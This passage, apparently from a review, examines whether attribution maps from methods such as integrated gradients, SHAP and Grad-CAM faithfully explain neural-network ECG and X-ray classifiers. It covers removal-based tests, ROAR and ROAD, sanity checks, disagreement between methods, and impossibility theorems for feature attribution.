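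Signals also vary in how readable their traces are. ECGs are easier to read because cardiologists have names for the visible patterns. Peter and colleagues contrast them with sound recordings, whose raw waveforms even experts can't interpret by eye. In their example, a network classifies speakers saying "nine" as male or female. The marks on the time map are scattered over the peaks of the waveform, while those on the frequency map are concentrated in the known pitch range of each speaker's voice.

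### Questions that a map leaves open

Suppose the attribution map is accurate and uses a sensible baseline. It marks the QRS complex for the label "right bundle branch block", and the cardiologist asks, "Why is this interval too long?"

The width of the QRS complex is a duration, not a property of any single voltage, so neither a clinician nor a patient can tell from the heatmap's colours whether the network used the width or something else about the complex, such as its steep edges. If the network does use width, they can't see whether its cutoff is 120 milliseconds or 140. A counterfactual would come closer to answering these questions.

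Combinations of segments are just as hard to read from the map. In the three-segment example with a flat line in the gaps, QRS alone raises the score by 0.60 and T alone by 0.10, but together they raise it by 0.80, which is 0.10 more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley calculation splits this extra 0.10 equally, so the map shows 0.65 for QRS and 0.15 for T, with no sign that part of each number depends on the other segment. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network. This is a serious gap for right bundle branch block, because the diagnosis depends on the double peak in V1 together with the broad S wave in V6. Peter and colleagues point out that a heat map can colour both leads but can't show that they matter as a pair.

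Attribution methods also have difficulty when the evidence is the absence of a feature. In atrial fibrillation, the P waves disappear and the beats come at irregular intervals. A cardiologist would point to the flat stretch where a P wave should be, but integrated gradients with a zero baseline assigns it almost no attribution because the signal there is near zero. Marking each R wave also does not show that the gaps between them are uneven.

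She also cannot use the map to judge whether the label is right, because the attributions add up just as well for a false score of 0.83 as for a correct one.

A clinician who asks for an explanation may want to know what has slowed conduction in the patient's heart. Scarring, a high potassium level or certain drugs can slow it. An attribution map describes how the model's score depends on the tracing, so to find the cause she has to check the medication list, the blood results and perhaps a scan.

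## Do attribution maps for time series show what the model used?

Some attribution maps show what the model used fairly well, and others are no better than chance. In the main tests on clinical signals, the best methods usually ranked the measurements a network depended on near the top, but KernelSHAP, a widely used method, often failed to beat a random ordering. The evidence that maps are reliable is much weaker for their exact numbers and for the map of any single patient.

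### Testing a map by removal

Researchers usually test a map by replacing the measurements that have the highest attributions with uninformative values, such as zeros or random noise, and running the network again. If the network depended on those measurements, its score should fall sharply.

Suppose the bundle branch block classifier gives a score of 0.83. The software replaces the 10% of voltages that the map ranks highest, and the score falls to 0.20. The relative drop is (0.83 − 0.20) / 0.83, or about 0.76. The developer also has to replace a random 10% of the voltages for comparison. If this lowers the score only to 0.75, a relative drop of about 0.10, the map has identified voltages the network depends on. If the random replacement also lowers the score to 0.20, the drop reflects the network's fragility rather than the map's choice of voltages.

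The developer can also work from the bottom of the ranking, where replacing voltages should hardly change the score.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) catalogues other tests of faithfulness and notes that they don't measure the same thing. One checks only completeness, so integrated gradients passes it automatically.

### Retraining the network

The removal test is hard to interpret because an ECG with noise in place of the QRS complex is unlike anything in the network's training data. The score may fall because the evidence is gone or because the network behaves erratically on unfamiliar input.

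In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a way around this called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The developer computes a map for every recording, replaces the top-ranked measurements in both the training and the test data, and trains a new network on the damaged recordings. Because the new network was trained on damaged recordings, a fall in accuracy should mean that useful information was removed.

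But ROAR scores the map by the new network's accuracy, while the map was meant to explain the original network. Turbé and colleagues argue that a network trained on different data may rely on different features, so ROAR measures how much information the data still contain. Suppose the original classifier used only lead V1 and a faithful map marked only V1. After the software erased V1, the new network could learn to recognise the block from V2 and V6. Accuracy would hardly fall, so the map would score poorly even though it was faithful.

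Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that ROAR can also leak the answer. For example, if a network distinguishes right bundle branch block from atrioventricular block, good maps would mark the QRS complex for the first condition and the PR interval for the second. Once ROAR blanks those segments, the retrained network can tell the diagnosis from the position of the gap, without using the remaining voltages.

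Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information, written *I*(*A*; *B*), which measures how much one learns about *B* from knowing *A*. Let *C* be the diagnosis, *M* the list of removed positions and *x*′ the damaged recording:

*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x*′)

The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. On the right, the first term is the information in the remaining voltages, which the test should measure, and the second is the information in the position of the gaps. The last term can cancel the second, but it is zero if the gaps' exact positions can be determined from the input, as they can when the software fills the gaps with a reserved value. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes the result as a spurious correlation between mask and label.

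Rong and colleagues therefore propose ROAD, "remove and debias", which fills each gap with noisy values interpolated from its neighbours so that the gap is hard to find. They report that ROAD ranks methods more consistently and can work without retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation. They developed it for images, and it may suit ECGs less well. At 500 samples a second, interpolation would restore an isolated missing voltage almost perfectly, so a map with scattered marks could look worse than it is.

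ROAR has a further problem that ROAD does not seem to fix. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that processing the finished map, for example by blurring it, changes ROAR's results, even though the blurring uses no information from the model.

### The first benchmark for time series

Another approach is to build artificial data where the location of the evidence is known. An early example for signals with several channels is *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), in which Ismail, Gunady and colleagues generated several kinds of background signal, shifted the values in a known block of time steps and channels, and trained networks to classify the results. They then compared gradient-based and removal-based attribution methods across recurrent networks, convolutional networks and Transformers.

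They also proposed temporal saliency rescaling, a correction that works with any attribution method. It scores each time step and each channel by masking them in turn, then multiplies the two scores. They report that this substantially improved the maps.

Turbé and colleagues object that the benchmark's constant shift is a static property, so a network can classify the data by averaging the values without learning any pattern over time. They also object that the benchmark assumes the network uses all the planted evidence and nothing else. A network might use only half of that evidence, and a faithful map would then lose points for marking only that half.

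### Training networks to expect damage

Turbé and colleagues tried to solve the problem of strange inputs without retraining after the removal. They added random noise to the recordings while training the original networks, so that noise would already be familiar input in the removal test. In each batch, they replaced between 0 and 80% of the values with noise, in blocks of one to seven time steps.

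They compared six methods: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP, KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling. They used a convolutional network, a Transformer and a Bi-LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the signal in both directions, and trained each on three datasets:

- Synthetic signals with six channels. Two randomly chosen channels contain a short burst of fast waves, and the network has to decide whether the two frequencies add up to at least 60. It can't do this from one channel or from an average value.
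- FordA, a public set of readings from a car subsystem, in which the network looks for an anomaly.
- The 6,877 ECGs, in which the network looks for right bundle branch block. The software cleaned each recording and reduced each lead to one average beat of 0.9 seconds, or 450 values.

The averaging cuts the data from 60,000 values per patient to 5,400, which makes the calculations manageable. But it removes the rhythm, so the ECG results can't show how well these methods explain a diagnosis that depends on rhythm, such as atrial fibrillation.

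Their main metric is the area under a curve. The horizontal axis is the fraction of the recording that the software has replaced, starting with the highest-ranked values, and the vertical axis is the relative drop in the network's score. The software replaces only values with positive attributions. Once it has replaced them all, the curve continues flat to the right-hand edge, which rewards methods that cause a large drop with few values. An area close to 1 means that the score collapsed almost at once. These are the areas for the ECG data:

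| Method | Bi-LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.619 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.262 | 0.357 | 0.584 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.326 | 0.313 | 0.581 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.156 | 0.465 | 0.539 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.165 | 0.280 | 0.441 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| Random ranking | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.156 |

Five of the six methods clearly beat the random ranking with every network, which is good evidence that their maps contain information about these networks. The sixth, KernelSHAP, did worse than random with the convolutional network and the Transformer. Across all three datasets, it did worse than random in four of the nine combinations of network and data, although the paper's text describes the drop as systematically larger than for a random selection.

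The result for KernelSHAP is surprising because it and Shapley sampling estimate the same kind of quantity, and both used the average recording as their baseline. KernelSHAP probably did worse because it has to fit thousands of attributions at once from a limited sample of runs. It might do much better if a developer grouped the voltages into a few dozen segments. A cardiologist who sees "SHAP values" on her screen therefore can't tell whether they come from one of the best methods in these tests or from the worst.

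The second metric also considers the bottom of the ranking. If *A* is the area when the software starts with the highest-ranked values and *B* the area when it starts with the lowest-ranked ones, the metric is:

*A*(1 − *B*) / [*A* + (1 − *B*)]

It can't exceed 0.5. On the ECGs with the Transformer, Shapley sampling scored 0.228 and KernelSHAP 0.051.

### The best method depends on the network

Shapley sampling had the highest area, or tied for it, in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was the convolutional network on ECGs, where DeepSHAP scored much higher. DeepSHAP also scored highest on the second metric for convolutional networks on all three datasets. With the Bi-LSTM, however, it scored less than half as much as Shapley sampling on the ECGs. Shapley sampling is the slowest of the six methods, so a company with a live display may want a faster one, and the best choice would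 depend on its network.

Outside medicine, too, the same explanation method can be faithful to one model and not to another. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (2026) tested explanations of systems that predict a user's next choice from earlier ones. On its faithfulness measure, where more negative is better, a method that traces attention weights scored −0.746 with one Transformer-based network and +0.930 with another on the same data. The second score means the method ranked the earlier choices in close to backwards order. A company that changes its network would therefore need to test the map again, even if the display looks the same.

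### A ranking, not a set of shares

Doctors may read an attribution of 0.1 as a tenth of the prediction. Turbé and colleagues tested whether this reading is justified. If it is, erasing the input values that hold 40% of the positive attribution should lower the prediction 40% as much as erasing all the input values with positive attribution.

None of the six methods followed this rule, and the size of the error varied with the network and the data. Turbé and colleagues conclude that attributions work more like a ranking. A value with an attribution of 0.1 should matter more than one with 0.05, but not necessarily twice as much.

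The test may cause part of the mismatch because it replaced values with noise, while the methods calculated attributions by comparing the patient's recording with average recordings or a sample of real ones. Interactions between measurements could also break the rule. Whatever the cause, a display showing "QRS complex: 65% of the decision" would be more precise than this evidence supports.

### The network that used one lead

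Turbé and colleagues also examined the tested maps for right bundle branch block. The Shapley sampling map marked a compact region that matches a feature cardiologists use for the diagnosis, while KernelSHAP's marks were scattered. The Shapley sampling map was also the one that showed the network relying almost entirely on a single lead.

The networks classified about 94% to 96% of the test ECGs correctly, so accuracy alone would not have revealed this. It would matter if a nurse misplaced that electrode. The removal scores make the finding more credible than an untested map would, though they are averages over many recordings. A developer could check the finding directly by replacing the other eleven leads with noise and seeing whether the predicted label stays the same.

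### Does the result apply to an ordinary device?

A company that trains its ECG classifier in the usual way can't assume that these scores apply to it. Training with up to 80% noise may make a network rely on many measurements, because any one of them could disappear. Ordinary training puts less pressure on a network to do this, so the network may depend on a few voltages. Turbé and colleagues argue against ROAR on the grounds that different training data can lead to different features. The same argument applies to their own networks when someone uses the results to support claims about a different device.

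If adding random noise during training didn't make the network's diagnoses less accurate, the company could sell that version and run the removal test on the actual product. If it instead trained a noisy copy just for the test, it would learn about the copy rather than the product.

Training networks with noise reduces the difference between the damaged test recordings and the training data, but the claim that the two have the same distribution is too strong. A block of seven time steps lasts 14 milliseconds, while the QRS complex in right bundle branch block lasts at least 120 milliseconds. Random blocks will rarely erase the whole complex and leave the rest of the beat intact, but a removal test guided by a good map may do that.

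In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on ordinary training. They ran removal tests on two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, with four public datasets, including FordA. Their score is the network's confidence after replacing the lowest-ranked points minus its confidence after replacing the highest-ranked points. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the ranking made no difference.

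For InceptionTime on FordA, integrated gradients averaged a score of 0.173 and plain gradients averaged −0.096 when zeros replaced the removed values. GradientSHAP scored 0.149 with zeros but −0.025 with random noise, so a developer could have called the same maps faithful or unfaithful depending on the replacement values.

The averages also hid a large difference between the two classes. Baer and colleagues penalize this difference by subtracting half the gap between the class scores, which leaves the score of the worse class when the classes are equal in size. The penalty lowered the score for integrated gradients from 0.173 to 0.000, meaning that the ranking made practically no difference for one of the classes.

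They suspect that the networks had learned to associate certain replacement values with one class. In an ECG, a flat stretch in place of the QRS complex shows no sign of bundle branch block, so a network might treat it as healthy. Replacing parts of a healthy recording would then never change the label, whatever the quality of the map. The near-zero scores may therefore come from a fault in the test rather than in the maps, but they still leave the company without evidence for half of its patients. The company would at least need to report the results for each diagnosis separately.

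### One patient at a time

Benchmark scores are averaged over many maps, so they may not reflect the quality of the single patient's map that a cardiologist looks at. Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024) studied how much individual results vary behind these averages in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*. They tested the same six methods and three types of network on a synthetic dataset and 20 public ones, including ECGs.

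In one test on the synthetic data, replacing the 15% of points that DeepSHAP ranked highest produced an average relative drop of 0.66 in the model's score. But the score hardly fell in two of the example recordings. In those two, the highest-ranked points were scattered along the whole signal instead of concentrated on the burst of fast waves that determined the label.

To measure this, they plot the drops for all the recordings and describe the distribution with two statistics. Skewness shows whether most recordings have large drops, with only a few failures. Kurtosis shows how tightly the drops cluster around their average. A method whose drops are consistently near zero can still score well on kurtosis, as KernelSHAP did in some of their tests, so a company that quoted only the kurtosis could make a useless map look reliable.

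KernelSHAP had the worst average performance on all 20 public datasets with all three networks. DeepSHAP did best with the convolutional network, and Shapley sampling did best with the Bi-LSTM and the Transformer. With those last two networks, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP worked well on some datasets but failed on others. These results confirm the earlier ranking on a much wider range of data, but they rely on the same testing method and so share its weaknesses.

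A small drop in the score for one patient doesn't prove that her map is wrong. Her ECG may show the block so clearly that the score stays high even after the strongest evidence is removed. Wei and colleagues examined this by training a Transformer to give less confident scores to borderline cases. The drops became larger and more consistent, but the methods ranked in the same order. A live display could run a removal test on every recording and warn the doctor when the score barely changes, but the doctor wouldn't know whether the map was wrong or the rest of the ECG still showed the block clearly.

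*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) shows the same gap between average and individual results in 30 series drawn at random from 174,685. On average, the attributions beat a random ordering by a margin that was very unlikely to be due to chance, but the standard deviation of the removal effect was about as large as its average. The paper claims only that the method is faithful across a population of series. That claim is reasonable for someone choosing a forecasting tool, but a doctor needs to know whether the explanation is faithful for a particular patient.

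### When the two kinds of test disagree

Removal tests and planted evidence should usually agree if they measure the same thing. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) compared them on eight synthetic datasets. They hid a pattern, such as a pulse or a short wave, at a random place in each noisy signal. The two classes differed only in how strong or how long the pattern was.

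The attribution maps were scored on how well they located the pattern and, separately, on how the model's output changed when the points they highlighted were removed. The maps scored better on location for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets, but better on removal for the other class in six of the eight. Within each dataset and class, the average correlation between the two scores was weak at best, ranging from −0.18 to 0.291.

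The removal test may be right even when the two tests disagree, because the planted pattern shows where the evidence was, and the network may have used only part of it. When the pattern was a sudden step up in level, for example, the maps tended to mark the edges of the step. A network needs only the edges to measure how long the step lasts, so those maps could be faithful and still score badly on location. Baer and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The experiment shows that a developer can't use a good score on one test to predict the score on the other, but it doesn't establish which score is closer to the truth.

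Newer work still mixes the two kinds of test and leaves this problem unresolved. *AnchorMoE* (2026) plants short patterns in four-channel signals and gives higher scores to maps that find them. In one of its datasets, another channel also contains a weak shift that differs between the classes, but the answer key does not mark it. If a network used that shift, a faithful map would lose points for showing it. Turbé and colleagues raised the same objection to the 2020 benchmark.

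*AnchorMoE* also retrains a separate network on the top 20% of time steps, so it has some of the same problems as ROAR. On the synthetic data, it scores maps only for correctly classified signals. A cardiologist needs the map most when the model misclassifies a signal, and this kind of test doesn't cover those cases.

*Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) follows a better procedure in several respects. It keeps the trained classifier fixed, defines three ways of filling the gaps, and includes random and reversed rankings as controls. If a ranking is informative, its reverse should do worse than random. However, the paper removes segments inside the model, where each stretch of signal is already a mixture of learned concepts. A developer testing an ECG network that works directly on voltages would still have to decide what to put in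 place of a removed heartbeat.

### What the available software can test

A company that wants to run such tests has many metrics to choose from, but few were designed for time series. In their August 2026 review, Peter and colleagues found that only three of the six software packages they examined could evaluate explanations as well as produce them. Together, the three offer 52 metrics, of which 27 rely on changing the input and 15 on a known correct answer. Most of these metrics will run on time series, but only two were developed specifically for them.

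Those two metrics compare a map with a known correct mask, and in these packages only synthetic datasets have such masks. The real clinical data in one package, from hospital records and a biobank, have none. A company can therefore show that its method finds planted patterns in artificial signals, but it can't use the same metrics on its patients' ECGs without first deciding which parts of each signal the mask should mark. If cardiologists drew the masks, the metrics would measure plausibility, meaning how well the maps match expert judgment.

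Some of the other metrics assume that each measurement matters independently of the rest, which is untrue of neighbouring voltages and overlapping leads in an ECG.

A removal test could also help a developer choose between packages that disagree, as the two versions of integrated gradients did. The map with the M-shaped complex looked more plausible, but running the test on both maps and a random ranking would give better evidence of which was more faithful.

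None of the 52 metrics can evaluate a map over frequencies. Adapting them is difficult because changing one frequency alters the signal at every moment, whereas erasing one moment leaves the rest of the recording unchanged. A developer whose network responds to the frequency of an oscillation would have to design both the map and the test of its faithfulness.

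## Why can a convincing explanation still mislead?

An attribution map can convince a doctor because it follows the shape of the recording or X-ray, even if it has little to do with the network. An accurate map can also mislead people who use it to answer a question it does not address. Most of the best-known experiments on these failures used photographs or chest X-rays and date from 2018 to 2022. Later work has softened some of their conclusions, and researchers have since proved limits on what an explanation can reveal about a complex model.

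### Maps that survive the loss of the learned weights

Suppose a developer replaces the learned weights of the bundle branch block classifier with random numbers, so that it classifies no better than chance. If the map colours the QRS complex as before, the colours can't depend on anything the network had learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this check for image classifiers. They randomised the network's weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map throughout. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a network. Such maps can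 still seem convincing, because the outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird".

With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had lost their learned weights, but the signs of the attributions became random almost at once. A display that uses one colour for all important points, whether they count for or against the label, would hide that change.

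*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the check itself can mislead because its results depend on the task. When several objects appeared in each image and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed. The paper still accepts that a map should depend on the model.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further objections. First, the check gives higher scores to maps that change more, so a map of random specks scores very well because it changes completely every time. Second, even a faithful map may stay partly the same. They write the network as *g*(φ(*x*)), where φ is the early layers and *g* the later ones. If φ ignores part of the input, no choice of *g* can recover it, so a faithful map should leave that part blank before and after *g* is randomised. This argument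 no longer applies once φ is randomised too, but many networks have skip connections, which copy signals past some layers and can preserve some of the network's behaviour.

Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, applied the check to ECGs, using a network trained to detect atrial fibrillation. They also ran a removal test, replacing the 30% of each recording that an explanation method ranked highest. They measured the effect on performance with the AUROC, which measures how well a model separates patients with a condition from those without it. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. Their networks scored above 0.95 before the replacement.

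| Method | Correlation with the original map after full randomisation | AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) | Above zero | About 0.50 |
| Plain gradient | Above zero | About 0.65 |
| DeepSHAP | Near zero | About 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | Near zero | 0.92 |

Grad-CAM passed the randomisation check, yet the network relied little on the stretches of signal that Grad-CAM marked. SmoothGrad partly failed the check but marked the stretches that mattered most to the network's output. Developers can therefore use the check to catch maps that don't depend on the network, but not to choose the best method. The ECG version of the check also covers only one network and one diagnosis.

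### Maps compared with radiologists

Many medical studies use saliency maps to show where a disease is. Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight methods of making these maps on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). They scored each map from 0 to 1, with high scores for maps that marked most of the diseased pixels and few others.

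For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, the best method scored 0.224, while a network trained specifically to outline the disease scored 0.404. Averaging the outlines that experts had drawn on other patients' X-rays produced a single picture, which was used for every patient. It still scored 0.142 and matched or beat most of the maps. For pneumonia, the equivalent picture scored 0.465 and beat seven of the eight methods. A map can evidently mark the right area fairly often just because the disease tends to appear there.

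XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image instead of single pixels, was the best method for both diseases, but it failed the weight-randomisation check on both sets of X-rays. XRAI forms its regions from the appearance of the image, which may explain why its maps looked sensible even when the network's weights were random. Guided backpropagation passed on both sets, unlike in the 2018 experiments. This difference fits the later finding that the result depends on the task.

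*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared saliency maps with radiologists' outlines. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding as the reference, and a separate group outlined them again to show how closely experts agree. Of the seven methods tested, Grad-CAM generally did best. In the July 2022 version of the paper, its maps overlapped with the reference 26.6% less on average than the second group's outlines did. The map's hottest point fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often than the point the radiologists chose.

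The averages combine very different results for individual findings. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56.1% better for consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung). The gap was largest for small findings and complicated shapes, as expected from a method that produces coarse maps. Accurate detection did not guarantee an accurate map. The network detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers with an AUROC of 0.969, but the map's hottest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time.

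The maps may still have been faithful despite these results. A network might recognise a collapsed lung from the drain that a surgeon has already inserted, and a faithful map would then mark the drain and miss the disease. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the network or the method was at fault. The distinction hardly matters to a radiologist who wants to find the lesion, because she would look in the wrong place either way. Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to locate the disease if the user wants to know its location.

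### Different maps for the same patient

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that popular explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Many of the data scientists they interviewed resolved such disagreements with ad hoc rules of thumb.

Arends and colleagues measured how much explanation methods disagree on ECGs. They trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, including right bundle branch block, and computed maps with twelve methods. Some closely related methods gave nearly the same maps, such as GradientSHAP and a smoothed form of integrated gradients, which had a correlation of 0.96. Correlations between different families of methods were uniformly low.

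Gradient and Shapley value maps can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. But a cardiologist who sees only red patches may wrongly assume that all methods measure the same thing.

Maps from the same method also changed when the network was retrained from a different random starting point. Average correlations between the ten networks' maps ranged from 0.29 for guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, to 0.82 for SmoothGrad. Arends and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the methods, citing the principle that models that behave identically should get the same attributions. But networks with similar accuracy may behave differently, and if one relies on lead V1 and another on V2, their maps should differ.

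*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. Suppose leads V1 and V2 carry the same evidence, and chance during training decides which one the network relies on more. A faithful ranking must put V1 first for one network and V2 first for another, so it changes with retraining. A ranking that never changes must be wrong about one of the networks. The only way to avoid the conflict is to rank the two leads as tied. In 68% of 77 public datasets, the most important feature changed with retraining.

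A hospital that installs an updated classifier could therefore see different maps for the same patients, even if accuracy is unchanged. Researchers who use maps to discover new signs of disease face a more serious problem, because an apparent discovery may disappear when they retrain the network.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Developers use maps to look for shortcuts, such as the single lead on which Turbé and colleagues' network seemed to rely. That shortcut was easy to see because each lead has its own place on the map. Suppose instead that one hospital treats most of the patients with bundle branch block, and its machines filter the signal slightly differently, which changes every voltage. A network that relied on the filter's effect might still produce a map that highlights the QRS complex, and a developer who didn't know about the filter would see nothing odd.

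Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether post-hoc explanations would reveal a network's reliance on an artefact to someone who didn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, they planted artefacts in training images so that networks verifiably relied on them. The explanation methods were ineffective, especially for artefacts with no distinct visible form, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on an artefact when it didn't.

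Even a faithful map can cause false alarms. Suppose channel A records the heart plus electrical interference, and channel B records only the interference. A model can clean up the signal by computing A − B. Channel B is not associated with any disease, but the model depends on it as much as on A. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such an input a suppressor variable and lists SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactuals among the methods that assign it importance. These methods correctly show that the model used B, but a doctor would be wrong to read the mark on B as a sign of disease, and a developer would be wrong to read it as a sign of a shortcut.

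### Why an attribution may not answer a "what if" question

Doctors may want to know how a model's score would change if the patient were slightly different, such as whether a slightly wider QRS complex would raise or lower it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that popular attribution methods can fail to answer such questions better than guessing.

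Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the change in score from the baseline.
- Linearity: if the score is a sum of separate functions, *f*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ), then input *j* gets the attribution it would get if *f*ⱼ were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the small range of values the doctor is asking about, as baselines such as zero or the training data usually do. Finally, the model must come from a family rich enough to include models that behave one way near the patient and another way further off. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

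Now suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Sensitivity and specificity are the success rates for the two behaviours, each taken for the least favourable model in the family. The theorem states:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives exactly 1, so the attribution guarantees nothing beyond a coin toss.

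Invented models with one input, the width of the QRS complex, show why the proof works. The patient's width is 130 milliseconds and the baseline is 90. Model A gives a score of 0.10 at the baseline and 0.80 at 130, where its score is still rising. Model B gives the same two scores, but its score peaked at 115 and is falling at 130. Completeness forces the attribution to be 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 for both models, so a reader can't tell from the attribution whether the score is rising or falling at 130. Models that behave identically near the patient's width can also have different attributions. A third model could match A exactly around 130 but give 0.60 at the baseline, and its attribution would be only 0.20. With many inputs, linearity allows the same construction for one input at a time.

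The theorem concerns the worst model in the family, while a company sells a network trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods such as plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. None of the data were clinical signals, so the size of the problem for ECGs remains uncertain.

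These results are compatible with the removal tests on time series, in which most methods clearly beat a random ranking. Those tests replace part of a recording with uninformative values, which is close to the baseline comparison that an attribution measures. Slightly changing the patient's own values tests something different. The paper gives a medical example of this confusion, a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain entry criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. The theorem does not support that inference.

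Several things escape the theorem. Attributions describe linear models correctly, and a plain gradient is reliable for a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, the developer can simply run the model again. If *L* is the fastest rate at which the score can change, δ the range of input values to search and ε the change worth detecting, then *n* random trials on one input will find a real effect with probability at least:

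1 − [1 − 2ε/(*L*δ)]ⁿ

With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials give a 92% chance. But the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten inputs would need about 20,000 trials for a chance above 90%, so searching 60,000 voltages this way is impractical. A developer could instead ask a narrower question, such as whether a wider QRS complex changes the label, and vary only the width, provided that the software can do so without distorting the rest of the beat.

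### What one explanation reveals about other patients

A doctor who sees that high potassium raised one patient's risk score may expect the model to treat similar patients the same way. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, asked when an explanation supports this kind of conclusion.

They start with *F*, the set of all models that the user considers possible. Once she sees the patient's score, only the models that give this score remain, and they form the set *F*(predict). The explanation narrows these to *F*(explain), the models that would also produce the same explanation. Now take a random sample *S* of other patients and list all the predictions that each set of models could make for them. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples, there is some chance that it shortens the list:

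P[*F*(explain) on *S* is a smaller set than *F*(predict) on *S*] > 0

This is a low bar, since ruling out a single pattern of predictions is enough. Common explanations nevertheless fail to clear it if the user knows too little about the model:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the user knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function, even one with a limit on its slope | Limits on the slope and on how fast the slope changes |
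| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's maximum depth |
| Any counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's maximum depth |
| The nearest counterfactual | None of the families above | Only that no closer one exists |

The proofs rely on the flexibility of complex models. For a gradient, one can give the function the required slope in a tiny region around the patient without changing the prediction for anyone in the sample. The argument for SHAP is less obvious because SHAP uses the model's output for many artificial patients. But each artificial patient shares at least one exact value with the real patient, and if the measurements are continuous, nobody in the sample shares any. The predictions of a deep enough tree can therefore change for the people in the sample while the SHAP values stay the same.

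The negative results still hold for any finite number of explanations, so a developer can't solve the problem by averaging SHAP values over thousands of patients.

The nearest counterfactual is an exception because it gives information about a whole region. It is the closest recording with a different label, so every recording closer to the patient's must have the same label as the patient's. Practical software searches for a close counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest, so this advantage usually disappears.

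The theorems cover tabular data, such as age and blood results, but not yet signals or images. They also concern only what a user can conclude with certainty. If a network is trained on real patients, its predictions are unlikely to change erratically near one patient's values, and the authors accept that explanations can be useful clues for developers exploring data or fixing code. But the doctor can't tell from the explanation alone that the model behaves this way. The provider could supply that information, for instance by stating how far the patient's values can move before the explanation changes. Günther and colleagues base their proposed explanation cards on such guarantees.

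### When the provider chooses the explanation

All of these problems can occur even when everyone is honest. *Post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose in adversarial contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers cases where the people giving and receiving an explanation have opposing interests. For example, a patient who believes a triage system wrongly sent her to the back of the queue wants to find its mistake, whereas the hospital and the provider would rather defend the decision.

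The provider chooses the explanation method, the baseline, and how many inputs to display. Several choices may be technically defensible, and a court usually has no agreed correct explanation to compare the result with. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for the law's transparency aims in such disputes. They wrote while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, but the final Act does not prescribe an explanation method either.

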